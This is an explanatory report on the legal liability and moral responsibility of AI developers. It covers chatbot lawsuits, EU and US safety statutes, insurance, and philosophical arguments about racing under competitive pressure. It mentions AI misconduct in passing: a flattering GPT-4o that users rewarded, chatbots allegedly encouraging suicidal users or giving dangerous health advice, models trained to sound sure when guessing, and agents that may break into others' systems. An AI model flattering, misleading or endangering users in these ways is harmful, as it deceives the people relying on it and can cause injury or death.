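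The defendants argued that the app was a service, but the judge held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design. She noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products, but that a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as one when a claimant blamed its design for distracting a driver. She likewise distinguished the app's design from its content. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content, while her complaints that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms concerned design. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US constitution would protect.

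On negligence, the judge found it enough that the defendants had allegedly released an app with a foreseeable risk they could control. The allegations she cited as showing that they knew of the risk include warnings from Google employees about LaMDA, the model that Google held back in 2021 while the app's founders still worked there. Evidence of one developer's caution can therefore help prove that another developer should have foreseen a risk.

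The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court reviewed the reasoning, and other courts are free to reject it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that such early wins might offer claimants "false hope". That warning seems fair about the law, though the ruling probably improved the family's bargaining position.

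### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and that it cut the model's safety testing to a week.

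OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

Even if the parents prove that OpenAI rushed its testing, they still have to connect the rush to their son's death. The rushed tests covered catastrophic risks, and more time for them would not necessarily have shown how the model behaved in long conversations with a suicidal teenager. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times after the launch. The parents' argument is stronger if they can show that OpenAI knew of this danger and skipped a test for it.

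On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought *Raine* together with eleven other cases and paused them all until one judge could take charge. OpenAI supported the move and Raine's father opposed it. According to the motion behind the order, eight of the suits, five of which concern deaths, allege a lack of reasonable safety testing and blame design features such as flattery, human mannerisms and a memory for intimate details. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the motion as a partisan presentation, which is true of any such motion.

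By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. That argument was still in dispute, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. No court has confirmed any of the allegations about GPT-4o's testing.

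Some of the people harmed had never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate alleges in federal court that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety protocols before launching GPT-4o, Courthouse News reported. The judge has refused to pause that case while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but the ruling did not decide who was to blame. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

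On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe and reliable, and of rushing releases with too little testing. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Because the suits rest largely on what OpenAI told the public, the states may not have to settle whether a chatbot is a product. These claims, too, are only allegations so far.

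### False statements and disclaimers

OpenAI has won one defamation case about a hallucination, *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Disclaimers were important to the court's conclusion that a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the claim for fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the document, and OpenAI's terms warned that ChatGPT's answers might be wrong. The journalist also soon established that the claim was false, and he never published it.

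The court also found no negligence. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The court refused to hold that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer can be negligent even if it is ahead of its rivals, but a claimant has to identify the precaution it failed to take. Today a claimant could point to retrieval, generating second answers or training the model to abstain from answering, all of which have published results.

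A disclaimer would protect a lab much less if someone were physically hurt. American courts generally don't let the maker of a new product disclaim liability for injuries. A warning can still help the maker's case, especially if the user read it and went ahead anyway.

False advice is also hard to classify as design or content. In a 1991 case brought by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, a federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court accepted that navigation charts for pilots were products, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one too. A chatbot's answer about a medicine consists of words, like the mushroom book, but people may also rely on it as a tool for a specific result, as pilots do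 with charts.

Courts may soon have to decide whether claims over ChatGPT's health advice are about design. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a ChatGPT schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The claimants have a better chance of keeping the claim about design if they present the missing safeguard as the defect, as the user did in the lookup example.

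### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles that software is a product, and its preamble includes AI systems. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came out in November, so the earlier directive, from 1985, will continue to govern them unless a later update changes them enough to count as new products.

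A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive also makes this easier to prove. Suppose the user with the two medicines lives in Munich. If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the lab to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the lookup tool, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three cases:

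- The lab fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that an injured person would still have excessive difficulty proving his case, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, but the lab can rebut the presumption.

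The lab can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would not help a lab that had already built a tool to correct the fault. Industry practice is irrelevant to the defence, as the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive in 1997. A lab that keeps control of its model also has to keep up with new knowledge after the launch. A better version released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

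The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover damaged reputations or purely financial losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a university that gives its model away.

The preamble to the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes "information" from the definition of a product, so European courts too will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information or part of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A chatbot's developer would probably cite that case. The claimant would answer that a newspaper prints an article once, whereas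 a chatbot is software that produces a new answer for each user.

### Statutes on testing and release

Injured people can sue only after the harm is done. Three recent statutes impose duties on the developers of the most capable models beforehand:

| Law | Main developers covered | Duties that affect design and release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
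| California's SB 53 | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments by launch | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Similar, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

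None of these laws sets a minimum testing period. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature removed it when they brought the law closer to California's.

Under California's law, a lab can now be fined, as well as criticized, for breaking the promises in its published framework. But it can still change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A lab that worries about being held to its promises therefore has a motive to promise less. Anthropic did so in February 2026, though for other reasons.

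The fines also differ greatly in size. OpenAI has recently been taking in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so a single Californian fine of that size would hardly offset the gain from an earlier launch. A fine of 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

Two other California laws, both in force since January 2026, deal more directly with injuries to individuals. One prevents a developer from arguing in court that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The other requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and allows people injured by a violation to sue.

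### Competition, insurance and catastrophe

Some economists think customers can enforce safety without much help from the courts. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout reviews the research and separates accidents that hurt a product's customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers can pay less for a dangerous product or stop using it. Competition between labs can therefore improve safety when buyers can see how safe each product is, and may even lead labs to take more precautions than are worth the cost.

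But competition can also weaken safety in ordinary products. If a research project cost $100 million and made each subscription worth a dollar more, a monopolist with 150 million subscribers would pay for it, but three rivals with 50 million each would not, unless they shared the cost. Buyers also cannot always see the danger. ChatGPT's users gave good ratings to the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the market rewarded the fault in that case. Trout concludes that the research on product accidents is mixed and that there is less evidence in this area of distortions that insurers could correct.

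Trout finds a stronger case for intervention when catastrophes hurt outsiders, because the victims are not customers who can take their business elsewhere and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a lab with $212 billion, roughly what Anthropic had after its share sale, faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. Preventing the disaster is worth $2 billion a year to society, but the lab's own expected loss is only about $212 million, plus the profits it would lose by going bankrupt. Firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales tend to take even less care.

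Insurance could make developers pay some of that cost earlier, because insurers charge premiums every year for a disaster that may never happen. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes that governments require the leading labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer owned jointly by the labs. That insurer could pay for safety research that no lab wants to fund alone, as American car insurers pay for crash tests.

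Accurate premiums alone would change the race little, because a lab would still weigh the same expected damage against the benefit of being first. To change that, the insurer would have to set conditions, such as minimum tests before a launch, and refuse to cover labs that broke them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has an interest in such a requirement, although the company did not fund the research. Nobody has shown that an insurer could price a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

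### Harms that the law does not reach

A lab that launches a model too early but harms nobody owes no compensation, because tort law generally requires an injury. The lab may also owe nothing if the model causes a purely financial loss, because American courts usually leave such losses to contract law. A business that loses money on a false answer may therefore have to seek compensation under terms of service that the lab wrote.

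Most product rules don't apply to models that a lab only uses internally, because nobody has bought them. A company can still sue for negligence if such a model breaks into its systems, and California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither the right to sue nor the reporting requirement gives outsiders a say in whether the lab keeps using the model.

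Court cases also move much more slowly than competition between developers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and more than two and a half years later no court has decided whether the company tested the model properly. Customers on OpenRouter had largely stopped using the model within a year. A manager choosing a launch date can count the customers gained or lost within weeks, while any damages may not fall due until several later models have been released and replaced.

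## Whether pressure from rivals excuses a developer

A manager who launches a model too early may never have to defend the decision in court, but other people can still ask whether it was wrong. Managers often answer that their rivals left them no choice. This could be a justification, meaning that the launch was right, or an excuse, meaning that it was wrong but most people would blame them less. For example, a driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital has a justification, but one who speeds because a lorry is tailgating him has at most an excuse.

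Responsibility also has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse it with liability, and that some philosophers put more weight on a duty to answer for what one has done. Three senses matter for a lab:

- Causing harm: the lab's decision brought the harm about or made it more likely.
- Answering for a choice: the lab owes its reasons to the people affected, and should put things right if the reasons were bad.
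- Changing the rules: the lab can help alter the conditions that push every developer towards bad choices.

### Someone else would build it anyway

A lab might argue as follows:

1. If we don't release this model, a rival will soon release one that is just as dangerous.
2. The same harm will therefore happen whatever we do.
3. A choice that makes no difference to the harm is not wrong.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, a 1975 paper that also appeared in Polish (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and says, correctly, that someone else would have taken it. Few people would accept the same excuse from a contract killer, but anyone who judges choices by their consequences, as Glover does, will find it hard to refute.

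Glover doesn't dispute that an act with no effect is harmless, but he argues that people are too quick to say their acts have none. Suppose 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, each has harmed someone. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

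Many harms from language models add up from small contributions. If five labs each let their chatbots guess a little more, people may not notice any one lab's contribution to the false claims they read, but each lab still caused some of them. Other harms are closer to all or nothing, like an election in which one vote beyond a majority changes nothing. Once anyone can download a model that helps criminals break into banks, a second such model may add little danger. The argument that one lab's release makes no difference is therefore strongest when the ability is already widely available, and it doesn't excuse the lab that releases it first.

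A rival also seldom replaces a withheld model completely or immediately. When Google held back LaMDA in 2021, the general public did not get a comparable chatbot until ChatGPT, about eighteen months later. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI restricted its similar model too, so the nearest rival did not fully replace it. Even a short delay can prevent injuries. If a faulty model would injure 100 people a year and a rival's equally faulty one is three months away, waiting could spare about 25 people.

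Glover's scientist might also do more useful research elsewhere after refusing, and a refusal on principle can lower colleagues' opinion of weapons work. Sometimes one person's choice leads others to make the same choice, and they in turn influence more people, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls this a spiral. Similarly, a lab that shortens its testing may lead a rival to shorten its own, which then puts pressure on a third lab.

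Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates how a worker's refusal can draw public attention even if the developer can fill the job. Anthropic could presumably hire another pretraining researcher, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's public statement had more than 115 million views. A replacement who quietly took the job would not have reached that many people. However, the views don't show that any lab changed its behaviour.

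Some people reject the idea that only the outcome matters. Glover quotes the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that others may suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean. He takes up a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses, nineteen more captives die. To use Glover's objection, a lab has to show that taking part makes things better, but a lab that says someone else would build the model claims only that its participation makes things no worse.

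### A less careful rival would take the lead

Developers who defend taking part usually claim that staying out would do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer has been to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that labs compete on, which he calls a "race to the top".

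This defence works only if the labs that would otherwise lead are less careful than the lab making it. That lab's influence must also reduce the danger by more than its own work adds, and there must be no better alternative, such as campaigning from outside for a binding rule.

Eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, which is some evidence of its influence on safety. But Anthropic also puts pressure on its rivals to move faster. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's lead in coding was one reason OpenAI hurried GPT-5. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's influence on safety outweighs this pressure.

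Labs also have difficulty judging how careful they are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "Savior's Trap" for a race in which each developer hurries because it thinks its rivals are less safe. The paper connects this with the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five labs has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one lab releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A lab that is the only one willing to go ahead should therefore doubt its own judgement.

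*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about countries, points out that the moral case for racing depends on one side's victory being much better for the world. To justify racing by the same reasoning, a lab only slightly more careful than its rival would need to show that the race itself adds very little danger.

Even if a lab is justified in competing, that doesn't excuse everything it does to keep its place. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a lab can't treat its safeguards and tests as already decided by its rivals. A lab that joins the race because it is more careful also weakens that reason each time it gives up care for speed.

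#### What the critics say

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, quotes him as saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that they are "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reported that he also criticized Anthropic's competitors. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of its models.

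Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, helped organise a group of employees who called its culture secretive and reckless. Sizzltek's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* says that he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He eventually kept them. He and other former employees also signed a June 2024 letter arguing that leading AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. His willingness to risk the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the danger.

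In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but doubts that Amodei should be the one to slow it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive deplored and was preparing to sell shares. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic judge its own restraint, but it doesn't refute Amodei's argument, since the leader may be best placed to slow down.

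### Pressure that labs create themselves

A lab that helps create the race can't treat it as an outside force, and each new lab gives the others another rival. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over concerns about safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

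*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) identifies the same circularity in another argument, about companies that might mistreat computer copies of human minds because their competitors would. If every company acted on that reasoning, they would together create the competition each uses to justify its actions, and most of that justification would disappear if they all ignored the reasoning.

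The labs also foresaw the pressure. Felstead cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company expressed concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A company that foresaw the pressure had years to prepare for it, for example by avoiding commitments it could meet only by staying ahead. Anthropic itself signed the contracts for $900.9 billion of compute that put it under pressure to keep growing.

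Labs can sometimes relieve this pressure. In September 2026, as Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI was planning to delay its sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its own sale two months later.

A lab that helped create the competitive pressure has a weaker excuse for giving in to it. But it still can't end the race by itself, and its rivals may continue without it if it slows down.

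### What fair competition allows

Competitors may do some things that would be unkind elsewhere. A shopkeeper may cut prices knowing that the shop across the road will lose customers. Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, explains that society accepts this because outsiders benefit, much as spectators benefit when athletes train harder than any of them would like. Taking steroids also forces other athletes to keep up, but it damages athletes' health. Athletes may want to win just as much in both cases, so Heath judges a method of competing by its effects on people rather than the motive behind it.

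His example from business is Hungarian paprika. In 1994 some producers ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, and added it to the spice to improve its colour. Buyers couldn't tell, and honest producers were under pressure to do the same. Officials eventually had to remove all paprika from the country's shops.

Heath concludes that companies may compete on price and quality but should not profit from buyers' ignorance or by pushing costs onto outsiders. They should follow the spirit of the law as well as its wording, and not start cheating because a rival does. He accepts that managers are under real pressure, since an honest firm may lose, but he holds that this pressure is "at best an excuse" and never a justification.

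By this standard, a lab may take a rival's customers with a better or cheaper model. Training a model to sound sure when it is guessing is closer to painting the paprika, because users can't tell that the answer is worse than it looks. The comparison isn't exact, since a guess is sometimes right. Launching an agent that may break into other companies' systems puts those companies at risk, even if every customer is happy with it.

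Heath also says that companies should not oppose rules designed to correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they lobbied against compulsory seat belts. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Whether OpenAI violated Heath's principle depends on whether the bill was a good one, which people still dispute. But a lab that helps defeat a rule that would also have bound its rivals has a weaker claim that the lack of such a rule left it no choice.

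In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue object that Heath's approach would permit significant harms even in a perfect market. They argue that in real markets it requires either too much of companies or too little. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, because every release does some harm to outsiders. A strict reading of Heath's approach would therefore forbid all releases, while a loose one would let each lab decide how much harm is acceptable. Heath concedes that competition would probably prevent any company from following all his rules in the near term.

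### Too many people to blame

Hundreds of people may work on a model. Some choose the training text, while others set the rewards, run the tests or approve the launch. Each can say that the result depended on everyone else. According to NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Thompson wrote about government officials, but in 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing.

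One of her cases was the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. No single mistake explains all the accidents. The software had faults, the manufacturer had removed the hardware safety locks used in earlier models, and the machine showed cryptic error messages so often that operators got used to continuing past them.

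It doesn't follow that nobody was responsible. Blame for an outcome doesn't have to add up to 100%. If two people together push a third off a bridge, each is fully guilty of murder. Where harm does divide into shares, Glover's example of the bandits shows that a small share is still harm.

People within a company also have different amounts of control over a release. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends whether to release a model and the company's leaders decide. A leader who launches a model despite a tester's warning has to explain why, while the tester has already done much of what the job allows. OpenAI later admitted that it was wrong to release the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, but it didn't name who made the decision.

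*A Tech Blame Game* warns that looking for one culprit may also turn one person into a scapegoat and hide the faults of the system. A lab can reduce both problems by recording, before each launch, who will decide, what they know and which objections they have overruled.

### Errors that nobody could prevent

Nissenbaum also described how software developers deny responsibility for errors by calling them inevitable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, revisits this barrier to accountability for systems that learn from data. A lab might argue that it isn't to blame when its chatbot misinforms someone, because every language model makes false statements and nobody is to blame for what they can't avoid.

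No developer can teach a model every fact, so some errors are unavoidable, but that doesn't mean every error is. A developer can usually train the model to abstain more often or connect it to a reliable source. It is still responsible for the errors it could have prevented with reasonable effort.

A developer that can't reduce a model's error rate any further still has to decide whether to release the model. Similarly, a surgeon who can't get an operation's death rate below 2% still has to decide whether the patient needs the operation and tell the patient about the risk. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time however hard its developer works. That is harmless if people use it to suggest names for a cat, but if they ask it a million questions a day about drug doses, it gives 20,000 wrong answers daily. The developer could stop it from answering dosing questions, offer it only to pharmacists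 who check the answers, or not release it.

A warning helps only if the user can act on it. If "This answer may be wrong" appears under every reply, a patient can't tell which answers to check. With a note that the chatbot found no source for a particular dose, the patient knows to check that dose. If a lab could have given the specific warning but chose the general one because a rival's chatbot sounded more confident, the lab is responsible for that choice, even though it couldn't have made the model perfect.

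### The duty to help change the rules

A lab with a good excuse for its own speed may still have a duty to make slower development possible for everyone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, describe responsible development as a collective action problem. Labs would all be better off being careful together, but each has a reason to be careless if it expects the others to be. In their analysis, being careful pays when

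p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance that the rival is careful. Careful development is worth a to the lab if the rival is careful and b if the rival is careless. Careless development is worth c and d in the same two cases.

Suppose a, b, c and d are 10, 2, 8 and 4. The lab should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be careful too. If courts or regulators lowered the payoff from carelessness by one unit, c and d would fall to 7 and 3, and a chance above 25% would be enough. But if beating a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 8, carelessness would have the higher payoff however much the lab trusted its rival. Labs in that position need a rule that changes the payoffs, because reassuring each other won't be enough.

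This makes it harder for a lab to claim it is helpless. It can raise its rivals' trust by letting outsiders check its safeguards, and it can support laws that make carelessness more expensive. Askell and her co-authors add that self-interest should make labs willing to pay for such measures. In the example, each lab would gain 6 units if both moved from careless to careful development, so a measure certain to achieve this would be worth up to 6 units to each. They also stress that labs can agree on a level of care and still compete on everything else.

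Self-regulation has had mixed success in other industries. Askell and colleagues describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants, as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that a government regulator can back the institute with penalties. If so, labs that sincerely want a common standard should welcome a regulator that can enforce it.

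In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. That is a good reason for labs to work on common rules, but it doesn't excuse them from the precautions they can take alone.

### Scale, guessing and the launch date

The three senses of responsibility apply differently to each of a lab's main choices:

| Choice | Causing harm | Answering for the choice | Changing the rules |
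|---|---|---|---|
| How much to scale up | Usually hard to trace to one lab, since each adds to a shared danger | Why the lab needs this much capability this soon | Support a common limit and ways to verify it |
| How readily the model guesses | Often direct, since a false answer misleads a particular user | Why the model answers when unsure, and what the lab tells users | Help replace tests that reward guessing |
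| When to launch | Direct if more testing would have revealed the fault | Who chose the date, and which tests were unfinished | Support minimum testing times and better access for outside evaluators |

Pressure from rivals is the best excuse for scaling, though an incomplete one. A lab that stops alone may lose its place without making the world much safer. But *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he also wants wider measures. He evidently thinks OpenAI has a choice despite its rivals.

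Labs also choose which abilities to pursue as they scale up. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but puts more effort into automating alignment research, because it expects AI systems to start improving themselves soon. Mowshowitz replies that a system built to do alignment research would look much like one that improves AI in general, and he would prefer progress in mathematics or medicine. OpenAI is accountable for its choice of priorities even if it couldn't safely leave the race.

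Pressure from rivals is a much weaker excuse for guessing, because Google's and Anthropic's leading models guess at very different rates even though the companies compete. A lab can also reduce the harm without waiting for an agreement, by marking uncertain answers or restricting risky uses. It may fairly say that a particular level of guessing serves its users best, but that is a claim about its product, and it should support the claim with evidence about those users.

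Whether competitive pressure excuses a lab's choice of launch date depends on what the lab knew and how much a delay would have hurt it. A small company that would go bankrupt if it launched three weeks late would have a stronger excuse than Anthropic, which could probably afford to go a quarter without a release. Pressure might explain, but would not justify, either company's decision to launch a model it knew was likely to hurt people.
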